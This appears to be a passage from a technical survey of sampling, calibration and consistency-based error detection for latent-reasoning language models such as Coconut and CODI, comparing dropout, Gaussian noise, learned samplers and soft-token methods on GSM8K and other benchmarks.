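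Their choice of $\alpha$ is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian reading. They picked it on validation data for each combination of model and benchmark. For Llama-2-7B-chat they used 0.07 on grade-school mathematics, 0.03 on commonsense questions and 0.09 on trivia, and for a Mistral model they used 0.03, 0.07 and 0.01 in the same order. A posterior over weights depends on the training data, so it cannot become three times wider when the user switches from commonsense questions to trivia. They also describe setting the noise once per model, relative to the size of its activations, which removes this inconsistency but still relies on validation data to choose the setting. Elsewhere they call their sampling a kind of "sensitivity analysis", and the flip formula supports that description without any assumption about posteriors.

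## Sampling only the final answer after deterministic reasoning

The simplest way to get varied outputs from Coconut or CODI is to keep the reasoning deterministic and sample only the answer tokens. Training fits the probabilities of these tokens at temperature 1, as in any language model, which makes 1 a natural temperature for sampling them. There is no comparable natural scale for noise added to a continuous thought.

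### Is one trajectory enough?

Wang, Vu and colleagues reject answer-stage sampling for Coconut because self-consistency relies on different lines of reasoning, and these samples all share one. Text chains can go wrong separately, so the correct ones can outvote the others. Answers decoded from one latent trajectory can't correct each other this way. Wang, Vu and colleagues instead built a sampler that turns dropout on during the continuous thoughts and off while the model writes the answer, so all the variation comes from the reasoning.

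The case for answer-stage sampling starts from what the different paths are for. A text model has to write out one particular chain before it answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write the probability of an answer $a$ as a sum over all the chains $y$ that end in it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} \pi(y \mid x).$$

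Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole chain and $A(y)$ is the answer it reaches. There are too many chains to add up, so self-consistency estimates the sum by sampling. If a latent model computed an equivalent sum internally, its answer distribution would already contain the result, and varying the reasoning path would add nothing.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the answer given only the question, $U(x)$, from uncertainty given the question and one line of reasoning, $U(x,r)$. In a text model, the two can differ greatly, because a written chain of reasoning often nearly determines the answer. In Coconut, the trajectory is a fixed function of the question, $h(x)$, so conditioning on it leaves the model's answer distribution unchanged, and $p(a \mid x, h(x)) = p(a \mid x)$.

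Training also gives that distribution a reason to be informative. Hao and colleagues apply a cross-entropy loss to the text that follows the continuous thoughts and leave the thoughts themselves out of the loss. By the last stage, the only text left is the answer. Suppose a group of problems puts the network in nearly the same final state, and the correct answer is 12 for 70% of them and 15 for the rest. If the model gives 12 a probability of $p$ and 15 the remainder, its average loss is

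$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

This is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, falls to its minimum of 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, and rises to 0.93 at $p = 0.95$. So the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each answer is right.

Coconut probably doesn't come close to this ideal, at least in arithmetic. An ideal latent model's greedy answer would be the one with the largest total probability over all chains, which is the answer majority voting aims to find. Voting usually beats a single greedy chain, so the ideal model should too. But Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, well below the 42.9% of a chain-of-thought model built on the same GPT-2 base. Coconut did beat chain-of-thought on ProsQA, a logic dataset that requires search, with 97.0% against 77.5%. However, a version trained on the same curriculum without any continuous thoughts reached 95.5%, so the thoughts may have contributed little to the improvement.

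### One temperature setting, two meanings

Suppose a text model can take three paths, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which lead to answers A, B and A. At temperature 1 it answers A with probability 0.7. An ideal latent model gives A a probability of 0.7 directly, so sampling its final answer produces the same distribution.

They stop agreeing at temperature 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the temperature acts on whole paths, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and A gets

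$$\frac{0.25+0.04}{0.25+0.09+0.04} \approx 0.76.$$

The answer-stage sampler squares the totals for the two answers instead, so A gets

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.84.$$

The entropies are about 0.55 nats for the text model and 0.43 nats for the latent one. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question for the text model but not for the latent one, although both models have the same underlying uncertainty.

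Real text samplers apply the temperature to each token, so the result also depends on where the paths branch. Suppose the first token separates the 0.5 path from the other two, and a later token splits those two 60 to 40 in favour of B. Temperature 0.5 leaves the first split even and sharpens the second to about 69 to 31. A then gets $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.31 \approx 0.65$, down from 0.7 at temperature 1. If the first token instead separates the two A paths from the B path, A gets 0.84, the same as in the latent model.

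The two samplers can even favour different answers. Suppose one path leads to A with probability 0.4, and two paths lead to B with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, giving B a total of 0.6. With a temperature of 0.25 applied to whole paths, the text sampler gives A about 57%, because A has the single most probable path. The answer-stage sampler applies the same temperature to the totals and gives B about 84%. Comparing text and latent reasoners at any shared temperature other than 1 therefore introduces a difference unrelated to how well each model detects its errors.

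### Reading the probabilities without sampling

Sampling the answer to a yes-or-no question is unnecessary, because one pass through the model gives the probability of each option, and the entropy can be calculated from those probabilities. If the likelier option has a probability of 0.7, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14. About 3% of the time, all ten samples would give the likelier option, and the estimated entropy would be zero.

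Short numbers take a little more work because a number can span several tokens. Software can multiply the token probabilities along each likely continuation and stop when the remaining probability is small. On GSM8K, Wang, Bai and colleagues read only the probability of the correct answer's first token. This is enough to measure how much perturbations move the model towards the right answer. It could mislead a monitor, since a model may give a number's first token a high probability but split the rest among several endings. A monitor also has no correct answer to start from, so it has to consider all the likely ones.

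Free-form answers still require sampling because there are too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, and many of them may share the same meaning. Drawing answers at temperature 1 and grouping them by entailment estimates the probability of each group, as it does for an ordinary model. Longer answers also restore some of the missing path diversity, because the first sentence the model writes affects the next.

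### Confident answers from a faulty trajectory

Suppose the third thought in a trajectory encodes the wrong quantity, and the model gives the resulting wrong number a probability of 0.98. If we sample ten answers, all ten will be that number about 82% of the time. Reading the probabilities directly is no better, because their entropy is only about 0.1 nats even though the answer is wrong.

Cross-entropy discourages such confident mistakes, since giving the right answer a probability of 0.02 produces a loss of 3.9. But the penalty applies only to training problems. Each has one correct answer, so a network that has memorised those answers can lower its loss by giving them probabilities near 1. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* that the GPT-2 version of CODI solved 82% of the training problems they examined and 42% of unseen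 ones. An average confidence of 0.8 would suit the training problems but be far too high for the unseen ones. Researchers would have to measure whether CODI's confidence falls along with its accuracy on unseen problems.

No one appears to have published a test of whether Coconut's or CODI's answer probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Vu and colleagues, who chose among Coconut's candidate answers by probability, saw no improvement and inferred poor calibration. That inference is weaker than it looks, because choosing among candidates for one problem is a different task from telling hard problems from easy ones. In the CODI experiments, small networks trained to predict success from the continuous thoughts ranked problems well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.86, but their scores for perturbed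 versions of the same trajectory correlated at only about 0.1 with how often those versions succeeded. Coconut's probabilities could likewise be unhelpful for choosing among answers to one problem but still useful for identifying which problems the model is likely to get wrong.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report some control runs that come close to a test of answer-stage sampling. The runs vary the temperature of CODI's answer decoder and list no noise on the latent steps. Each of 300 problems received 16 answers, and the experiment counted the problems with a mixture of right and wrong ones:

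| Setting (CODI on GPT-2) | Average accuracy | Problems with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no noise | 42.3% | 0% |
| Answer temperature 0.5 | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Answer temperature 1 | 40.1% | 31.8% |
| Greedy answer, latent noise at scale 1 | 39.2% | 28.4% |

Sampling the answer at temperature 1 produced both right and wrong answers on slightly more problems than the latent noise did, and it reduced accuracy slightly less. So answers can vary even when the trajectory is fixed. But the share of problems with 16 right answers can't exceed the average accuracy of 40.1%, and 31.8% of problems had mixed results, so at least 28% got 16 wrong answers. The table doesn't distinguish 16 copies of one wrong number, which would pass a consistency check, from 16 different wrong numbers, which would fail it.

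The same runs could be used to test calibration. If every answer's probability equals its chance of being right, an answer drawn at temperature 1 is correct with probability $\sum_a p(a)^2$, which is also the probability that two independent draws agree. With an average accuracy of 40.1%, two of CODI's answers to the same problem should therefore match about 40% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that the model is overconfident. A rate near 40% would support calibration but not prove it, because overconfidence on some problems could cancel out underconfidence on others.

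In models that reason in text, reasoning can worsen the calibration of one confidence score and improve that of another. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It uses expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Written reasoning worsened the calibration of a probability-based score in most settings. For InternVL3-9B on the MathVista benchmark, for example, that score's error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of sampled consistency in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. Without reasoning, the probability-based score had the lowest error in 13 of 16 settings, and with reasoning, consistency did.

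That supports the objection to relying on one path, if latent reasoning behaves like written reasoning. But part of the damage in text models may come from conditioning on one randomly chosen chain, which makes that chain's conclusion look nearly certain. Coconut doesn't choose a chain at random, so in this respect it resembles a model that answers directly.

*Know What You Know* (2026) offers some support for measuring uncertainty in the final answer. It tested two text reasoners distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 problems, with eight runs of each problem. Entropy over the final answer predicted errors better than entropy over the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.745 in the smaller model and 0.738 against 0.700 in the larger one. But each run sampled its own reasoning chain, so the result doesn't show how well answer entropy predicts errors when the chain is fixed.

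A single trajectory can also contain signs of error that don't appear in the sampled answers. One of the small networks in the CODI experiments used only the last continuous thought and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. This method needs no repeated runs, but unlike a consistency monitor, it needs labelled examples for training.

### Switching to text early

Alternatives that have disappeared by the time Coconut answers may still be visible earlier. Hao and colleagues looked for them by moving the marker that ends latent mode, so that the model had to write the rest of its reasoning in words after $k$ continuous thoughts, with $k$ from 0 to 6. The probabilities of its first words show how likely the model is to take each next step.

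They did this on ProsQA, whose questions consist of statements about invented categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The statements form a branching graph, and the model has to find the path from a named individual to the right category. In one example, Alex belongs to four categories at the first step. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability to "lempus", but at 0.33 this was not much above the 0.25 of an even split. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. When the model had to continue in text after one thought, it ended at an irrelevant category, but when it continued after two thoughts, it solved the problem.

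Across the test set, the probability was spread more evenly across the top three candidates after the first thought than after the second. The probabilities were also more accurate for categories near the end of a branch, where less remains to be searched. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several branches open and gradually drops the bad ones.

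Switching to text early lets a monitor recover alternatives without choosing a noise scale. Training has also shaped the probabilities to some extent, because earlier stages of the curriculum taught the model to continue in text after a few thoughts. In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) instead measured the top token probability during the latent steps. They found values between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, and they too concluded that the model keeps several paths open. Low values could also mean that a continuous thought doesn't resemble any single word, since the loss never required it to.

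Early spread may also reflect unfinished reasoning. Coconut solves 97% of ProsQA, so a model that has not settled on an answer after one thought usually gets it right in the end. Early spread would be a useful warning only if it were greater on the 3% Coconut gets wrong, which Hao and colleagues don't test. When CODI was stopped at different points on GSM8K, its answers were right 23% of the time before the first latent step, 36% after three steps and 42% after six, so an early answer that differs from the final one may just be premature.

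*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disputes the tree-search interpretation and argues that Coconut's thoughts are closer to placeholders and that the model exploits shortcuts in the data.

The measured uncertainty also depends on how one reads the hidden state. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from Coconut and CODI models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and kept the questions that produced both answers. At each latent step, they recorded the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is high when both remain possible. This probability was low from the first step when they scored "yes" and "no" in a fixed answer template, as if the answer were already settled. When they placed the same hidden state in a separate probing prompt, the probability was much higher and dropped only at the last step.

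## Sampling experiments on latent reasoning models

Researchers have added noise to the continuous thoughts to vary the reasoning itself. Three studies did this with Coconut, mainly on the 1,319 word problems in the GSM8K test set. The goal in all three was to get more correct answers from repeated runs, not to detect errors, so they are only indirectly relevant to consistency monitors.

### Dropout in Coconut's reasoning steps

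Wang, Vu and colleagues trained Coconut on GPT-2 with the original recipe and six continuous thoughts per problem. Their sampler used the same dropout rate as training, but only during the thoughts. They ran each problem up to 32 times:

| Runs per problem | Distinct answers | Pass@N | Majority vote | Choice by answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% |
| 4 | 1.72 | 38.67% | 31.61% | 30.48% |
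| 8 | 2.16 | 41.02% | 31.24% | 29.87% |
| 16 | 2.62 | 42.61% | 32.15% | 31.39% |
| 32 | 3.17 | 44.43% | 32.15% | 30.71% |

With 32 runs, at least one answer was correct for 176 more problems than a single run solved, but the majority vote got only 14 more right. A single run with dropout was slightly less accurate than one without noise, so even that small gain may not be real progress. You and colleagues measured 34.0% accuracy for the released Coconut model without noise. If the retrained model was about as accurate, voting over 32 noisy runs was worse than running it once without noise.

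The answer counts help explain why. Self-consistency relies on wrong chains giving different answers. On average, 9.84 of the 32 runs were correct and 15.88 gave the most common wrong answer, so roughly 72% of the wrong runs gave the same answer.

Wang, Vu and colleagues emphasise instead that the most common wrong answer always outnumbers the correct answers. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a model that is right 31% of the time will show that pattern even with one run per problem, where the average counts are 0.69 wrong and 0.31 correct.

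More samples often raise pass@N without improving the vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as samples accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, while pass@N keeps rising on any problem where the correct answer has some chance of appearing. If the most common answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more reliably wrong. Bay and Yearick call this limit on voting the "modal ceiling".

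Voting can still help a lot below that ceiling. In the token-sampling logs that Bay and Yearick analyse, Llama-3-8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems with one sample and 87% by voting, and for practically every problem at least one of 10,000 samples was correct. Voting raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model from about 27% to 45% on 500 competition problems. For more than half of the problems it got right by voting, fewer than half of its samples were correct, but the correct answer still got the most votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

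Majority voting can also fail with token sampling. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small text models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, and agreement among answers did not track correctness. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the Llama models, so some of Coconut's difficulty with voting may come from model size rather than from latent reasoning.

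### Dropout compared with Gaussian noise

You and colleagues tested dropout and Gaussian noise side by side. Both of their algorithms encode the question once and then generate each trajectory one thought at a time. The dropout version draws a new random mask $m_t$ at every step and computes the next thought with the masked weights:

$$\theta_t = \theta \odot m_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = f_{\theta_t}(h_{1:t}, x).$$

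The Gaussian version leaves the weights alone. It adds noise to each thought before feeding it back:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \epsilon_t, \quad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad h_{t+1} = f_\theta(\tilde h_{1:t}, x).$$

When the latent steps end, the unmasked network writes the answer, and the whole loop starts again for the next run.

The experiments used released versions of Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, and CoLaR, a Llama-3.2-1B model that compresses written reasoning into a variable number of latent steps. Each method was tuned for the highest pass@64 over dropout rates from 0 to 1 and noise scales from 0.01 to 1.5. The dropout rates that worked well were far smaller for the Llama models (0.01 to 0.03) than for the GPT-2 models (0.1 to 0.3), and so were the noise scales.

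Pass@N rose with the number of runs under both kinds of noise, with diminishing returns, and was almost always higher with dropout. At 64 runs, Coconut and CODI had nearly the same pass@N even though CODI is clearly better on a single run, which is a reason to be careful with the measure.

To find out how much variety is useful, You and colleagues measured *diversity*, the average cosine dissimilarity between the thoughts of different runs at the same step. Cosine dissimilarity measures how much two vectors differ in direction, regardless of their lengths. Pass@N peaked at moderate diversity, presumably because runs that are too similar repeat each other and runs that are too different no longer reason properly. Beyond the peak, pass@N fell sharply with dropout but held steady or rose with Gaussian noise.

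Their explanation is geometric. In two-dimensional plots of sampled thoughts, dropout moved the thoughts away from the clean one in particular directions, while Gaussian noise spread them around it. For an easy question, the correct runs were close to the clean thought, where more of the Gaussian samples fell. For a hard question, the correct runs were further away, and dropout samples landed near them more often. This account is reasonable, but the plots show only one easy question and one hard one, and the projection method (t-SNE) distorts distances.

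If dropout does drift in this way, noisy runs could all move in the same direction and agree on an answer the clean model would not give. A monitor that counted only the noisy answers would then report high confidence, so it should at least check whether the clean answer is among them.

You and colleagues also found that dropout produced similar diversity at all six steps, while the diversity from Gaussian noise fluctuated. They interpret this steadiness as a sign that dropout follows the model's uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that dropout's effect grows with the size of the activations, because it removes a proportion of the activity in a layer, whereas fixed Gaussian noise affects short vectors more than long ones. Cosine dissimilarity ignores length, so dropout would look steady whether or not the model was uncertain.

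The gains were much smaller on some other models, such as Render-of-Thought, which learns its latent reasoning from images of written reasoning. Its 4-billion-parameter version solved 37.5% of GSM8K in a clean run and 39.7% at pass@16 with dropout, a gain of about 29 problems. The 2-billion version went from 23.3% to 25.7% with eight runs and gained nothing from eight more. But Latent-SFT, which uses a 1-billion-parameter Llama, rose from 44.5% to 64.9%, so the results vary a lot between architectures.

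### Picking the right run

Because voting helped so little, both groups trained *reward models*, networks that score runs so that software can keep the best one. To label a thought for training, they continued the reasoning from that point many times and counted how often it ended in the correct answer.

Wang, Vu and colleagues added scoring layers to Coconut itself, because no other model can interpret its thoughts. One version scored individual thoughts and another scored whole runs. The best result was 33.36% with 16 runs, compared with 31.08% for one run and a pass@16 of 42.61%. Using the last, lowest, highest or average thought score made little difference.

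The model that scored whole runs had some value as a classifier. In a test set where 18% of the runs were correct, it approved 76% of the correct ones, and 39% of the runs it approved were correct. But using it to choose among 32 runs gave only 31.39% accuracy. Like the small networks tested on CODI, it may have learned mostly which problems are easy, which doesn't help in choosing between runs of the same problem.

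You and colleagues trained their reward model to make the comparison within each problem. For every training problem they sampled eight trajectories, continued each thought 128 times to label it, and discarded problems where the runs were all right or all wrong. The model gives thought $n$ at step $t$ a score $r_t^{(n)}$, and a softmax compares it with the other runs at the same step:

$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{n'}\exp(r_t^{(n')})}.$$

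Training raises this probability for thoughts that more often lead to the correct answer. At inference, the run with the highest total score wins.

The reward model scored 35.4% on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for majority voting. The write-up gives the number of runs as 8 in one place and 32 in another. On GSM8K-Hard, which has larger numbers, the reward model scored 7.8% and voting 6.1%. When trained on each thought separately, without the comparison, the reward model scored 33.5% on GSM8K, no better than voting.

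A clean run of Coconut scored 34.0% and 7.0% on the same two benchmarks, and voting scored lower on both. A scorer with random, untrained weights, which picks a run more or less arbitrarily, got 28.9% on GSM8K. This suggests that dropout lowered a single run's accuracy by about five points. Voting recovered most of that loss, and the reward model scored 1.4 points above the clean run, a difference of about 18 problems.

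You et al. describe Coconut with repeated sampling as outperforming chain-of-thought on the same GPT-2 base. They compare Coconut's pass@4 of 46.7% with the 42.9% accuracy of a single written chain. When the reward model chose one of Coconut's four runs, accuracy was 34.5%. The chain-of-thought model's own pass@4 was 50.7%.

Latent sampling is much faster than sampling written chains. Thirty-two Coconut runs took 1.3 seconds per question on the study's hardware, compared with 9.8 seconds for 32 written chains. If disagreement between latent runs turned out to be informative, measuring it would take little time.

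### What pass@N can show

If a run solves a given problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs solves it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Averaging this over problems gives the form of pass@N that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses. A correct answer that appears in one run out of twenty therefore counts as a success 81% of the time when $N = 32$, even though the model may have given a different answer in nearly all the other runs.

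The rise in pass@N is still meaningful, because answers to GSM8K problems are numbers and a random number is rarely right. A gain of 13 points over 32 runs is good evidence that the noise moves the network into states from which it can compute correct answers that a single run misses. It is weaker evidence that the thoughts did the computing, since Wang, Vu and colleagues still got some correct answers after replacing Coconut's thoughts entirely with noise.

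The main defect of pass@N for a consistency monitor is that once one run is right, the other runs don't affect the score. Suppose the clean model gets one problem right and another wrong. Under weak noise, every run repeats the clean answer, so pass@64 averages 50%. If under strong noise 20% of runs are right on the first problem and 3% on the second, with the remaining answers scattered, pass@64 is almost 100% on the first and 86% on the second, averaging 93%.

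Measured by pass@64, the strong noise is far better. But it lowers the accuracy of a single run from 50% to 11.5%, and it makes the answers disagree heavily on both problems, including the one the model solved without noise. A monitor needs noise that keeps correct answers consistent while making wrong ones vary. Pass@64 barely penalizes noise that makes correct answers vary too, as long as a few of the 64 runs are still correct.

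You et al. chose their dropout rates and noise scales to maximise this quantity. Those settings make sense when there is a reliable way to check answers, such as a test suite for code, but there is no particular reason to expect disagreement to predict errors best at those settings.

Voting results also don't show whether disagreement between runs can reveal errors. Suppose that all ten runs agree whenever a model is right, and split six to four between two wrong answers whenever it is wrong. Voting would gain nothing over a single run, but answer entropy would identify every error, with an AUROC of 1. Testing a monitor requires comparing the disagreement on problems the model gets right with the disagreement on problems it gets wrong, and none of the three studies reports that comparison.

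### Sampling gain and distribution shift

The *GTS* study by Wang, Bai and colleagues looks at how noise changes the model's answer probabilities, which is more informative than counting hits. For each problem they generated 32 noisy trajectories and recorded the probability $p_\tau$ of the correct answer's first token after each trajectory $\tau$. They converted it to log-odds,

$$s_\tau = \ln p_\tau - \ln(1-p_\tau),$$

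and subtracted the log-odds after the clean trajectory. The largest of the 32 differences is the *sampling gain* for that problem. If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 after the clean trajectory and 0.4 after the best noisy one, the gain is about 0.98.

They also measured *distribution shift*, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer-token probabilities with and without noise. It is zero when the noise leaves these probabilities unchanged and grows as the two distributions become more different, whether or not the change is an improvement.

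| Model and sampler | Average gain | Problems with gain above 0.5 | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token sampling at temperature 1 | 9.94 | 62% | 0.29 |
| GPT-2, dropout 0.1 | 9.64 | 58% | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, dropout 0.5 | 3.89 | 57% | 0.67 |
| Coconut, dropout 0.1 | 1.09 | 61% | 0.05 |
| Coconut, dropout 0.5 | −0.87 | 40% | 0.28 |
| Coconut, Gaussian noise with scale 1 | 0.34 | 51% | 0.20 |
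| Coconut, learned sampler | 1.84 | 82% | 0.11 |
| CODI, dropout 0.1 | 0.53 | 31% | 0.01 |
| CODI, learned sampler | 1.15 | 70% | 0.10 |

GPT-2 here is a text model that writes out its reasoning. Raising Coconut's dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the shift in its answer distribution more than fivefold but turned the gain negative, so larger shifts were not more useful. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that heuristic noise tends to be either too weak for exploration or strong enough to damage the reasoning.

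Token sampling on GPT-2 scored 9.94, while dropout on Coconut scored 1.09. This gap is mostly due to the difference between written and latent reasoning rather than between a trained sampler and dropout, since dropout at 0.1 scored 9.64 on GPT-2. A written chain can nearly determine the answer, so a different chain can move the correct token from almost impossible to almost certain. By the share of problems with a gain above 0.5, token sampling on GPT-2 and mild dropout on Coconut were practically equal.

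A positive gain is also easy to get, because the measure keeps the best of 32 attempts. If the noise changed the log-odds at random, with a mean change of zero and a standard deviation of 0.53, the largest of 32 independent changes would average about 1.1, which matches Coconut's result with mild dropout. So that result doesn't show that dropout tends to move Coconut towards the right answer.

The negative gain at a rate of 0.5 is more informative, because even the best of 32 runs was worse on average than the clean run. Some of this decline could be harmless. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-odds drop by 4.6 but the answer stays the same. Since 40% of problems still gained more than 0.5, large drops on easy problems may account for some of the negative average.

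A monitor couldn't use sampling gain, because calculating it requires the correct answer, but it could measure distribution shift on any question. That would be worthwhile only if the shift is larger when the model is wrong. The published figures are averages over all the problems, so they don't show whether it is.

### A sampler trained to find correct answers

The learned sampler in the table is the Gaussian Thought Sampler, or GTS. Fixed Gaussian noise has the same scale on every question. GTS instead has two small networks that read the current thought $h_k$ and predict a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the noise:

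$$z_k \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(h_k),\ \text{diag}(\sigma^2(h_k))\right), \qquad \tilde h_k = h_k + z_k.$$

GTS keeps the latent reasoner's weights frozen and adds about 1.8% to Coconut's parameter count. It perturbs only the first five thoughts, because the sixth does not feed into another thought. A minimum standard deviation of 0.135 keeps the noise from shrinking to zero.

This gives every perturbation an explicit probability density, which a plain latent reasoner lacks. The usual reinforcement learning methods need this density because they train a model by making successful actions more probable. *SLPO* (2026) identifies the missing probabilities as the main obstacle to training latent reasoners with reinforcement learning.

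Wang, Bai and colleagues trained GTS on 20,000 problems with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem they sampled 32 trajectories, decoded the answers greedily and rewarded trajectory $i$ with

$$r^{(i)} = r_0\left(2\,\mathbb{1}[a^{(i)} = y^\star] - 1\right) + \alpha\, s^{(i)}.$$

With $r_0 = 1$, the first term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second, with $\alpha = 0.2$, makes a small adjustment for confidence by comparing correct answers to the same problem with each other, and wrong answers with each other, according to their probability. A correct answer that is one standard deviation more confident than the average for its group gets about 1.15, and a wrong answer equally far above its group's average gets about −1.15. GRPO then standardises the 32 rewards for each problem and makes the perturbations with above-average rewards more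 likely.

GTS had higher pass@N than dropout and fixed Gaussian noise at moderate and large numbers of runs. With up to 128 runs, Coconut's score rose from roughly 35% to 55% and CODI's from 48% to 58%. GTS kept its advantage on three other arithmetic benchmarks without retraining. Fixed Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than GTS at moderate numbers of runs, but fewer of them were useful.

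Disagreement among GTS runs does not reliably measure the base model's uncertainty. The predicted mean $\mu$ changes the reasoning systematically, so the runs no longer vary around the base model's own trajectory. Suppose plain Coconut is close to a toss-up on some problem, and GTS has learned to steer problems of that kind to the correct answer in 95% of runs. The GTS runs now mostly agree, and the samples no longer show the base model's uncertainty. That is fine for someone who uses the steered system's answers, but it would mislead someone who uses GTS only to check plain Coconut's answers.

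The confidence term complicates this further. When the 32 answers to a training problem are all wrong or all right, the first term is the same for each of them and drops out in the standardisation, leaving only the confidence adjustment. Training then favours perturbations that make the model less confident in its answers if they are wrong and more confident if they are right. A monitor would benefit if this carried over to new problems, but the sampler would have learned it from labelled answers, so it would be closer to a trained error detector than to a measurement of the base model's knowledge.

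Wang, Bai and colleagues describe their task as a search for correct trajectories. They state that accurate uncertainty estimation need not be the best strategy for this search, so they don't try to approximate a posterior over weights.

Other groups have trained the latent reasoner itself by reinforcement learning. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that applying GRPO directly is unstable, partly because noisy exploration takes the thoughts outside the region the model can use. *LaDi-RL* (2026) and *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) sample several latent thoughts and then several answers from each. *LaDi-RL* bases the training signal for each thought on the average reward of its answers.

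A monitor could use the two-level design to find where disagreement between answers comes from. Suppose half of all answers are A and half are B. If every reasoning trajectory leads to an even mixture, the disagreement comes from sampling the answer, and the noise in the reasoning adds none. If half of the trajectories always lead to A and the others always lead to B, all of the disagreement comes from the noise in the reasoning. Sampling one answer per trajectory can't distinguish these cases, and greedy decoding, which the GTS experiments use, hides the disagreement in the first case.

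### Errors that every noisy run repeats

The most direct evidence for monitors comes from Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos's *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026). They tested Coconut, CODI and PCCoT (a relative of CODI that updates its thoughts in parallel), all on Llama-3.2-1B. Of six noise scales, they chose the largest that kept single-run accuracy within two points of the clean run on 500 validation questions, rather than tuning the noise for pass@N. They then ran each test problem 16 times and counted how many of the clean run's errors all 16 runs repeated.

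| Model | Clean run | Pass@16 | Vote of 16 | Distinct answers | Errors all 16 runs repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 55.6% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 1.46 | 51% |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 54.9% | 52.2% | 1.31 | 58% |
| Coconut | 36.0% | 40.6% | 34.5% | 1.89 | 34% |
| FLaRe (decoded) | 61.2% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 3.41 | 6% |

Voting was worse than the clean run for all three models with added noise. The last column matters more for a monitor. CODI got about 590 test problems wrong, and on about 300 of them all 16 noisy runs gave the same wrong answer. Answer entropy is zero on those problems, so no entropy threshold can flag them without flagging every question.

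This limits the AUROC, because an error with zero entropy can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half. Even if the noise disturbed no correct answers, the AUROC for CODI could not exceed $0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.5 \approx 0.75$. The limits for PCCoT and Coconut are 0.71 and 0.83. Real scores would be lower, because noise also disturbs some correct answers. These limits apply to 16 runs at these noise scales. Stronger noise would make more of the repeated errors vary between runs, but it would also change more of the correct answers.

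Ouali and colleagues propose FLaRe, a model trained to reason from random noise. An autoencoder compresses written reasoning into eight vectors, and the model learns to turn noise into such a set of vectors for a given question, so different noise produces different reasoning. Training on several written solutions per question encourages it to cover more than one valid route. Only 6% of its errors persisted across all 16 runs, and voting improved its accuracy by 3.2 points.

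Those figures come from a separate decoder that writes each latent thought out as a chain of reasoning. Ouali and colleagues use the decoder for analysis, but FLaRe normally answers directly from the vectors. With direct answers, voting raised accuracy only from 55.3% to 55.6%. Further training on its own correct solutions raised the model's direct accuracy to 59.1%, but voting lowered it to 58.2%. The extra training also reduced the number of distinct direct answers per question from 2.68 to 1.93.

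## Restoring randomness through soft tokens

Coconut bypasses the vocabulary while it reasons, so any noise in its reasoning has to come from outside the model. With soft tokens, the model still computes a probability for every word at every step and omits only the random draw, so researchers can use those probabilities to restore the randomness.

### Soft thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, showed how existing language models can reason this way without retraining. At each step, the model computes its next-token probabilities $p_i$ as usual. The software then averages the token embeddings $e_i$, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the result back as the next input:

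$$s = \sum_i p_i\,e_i.$$

If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". Once the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer by sampling ordinary tokens.

Nothing in this sum is random, so the reasoning is as repeatable as Coconut's. Zhang and colleagues justify it as an approximation to the sum over chains that self-consistency estimates by sampling. For the first step, with question $x$, answer $y$ and first token $t$, the approximation is

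$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t) \approx p(y \mid x, s).$$

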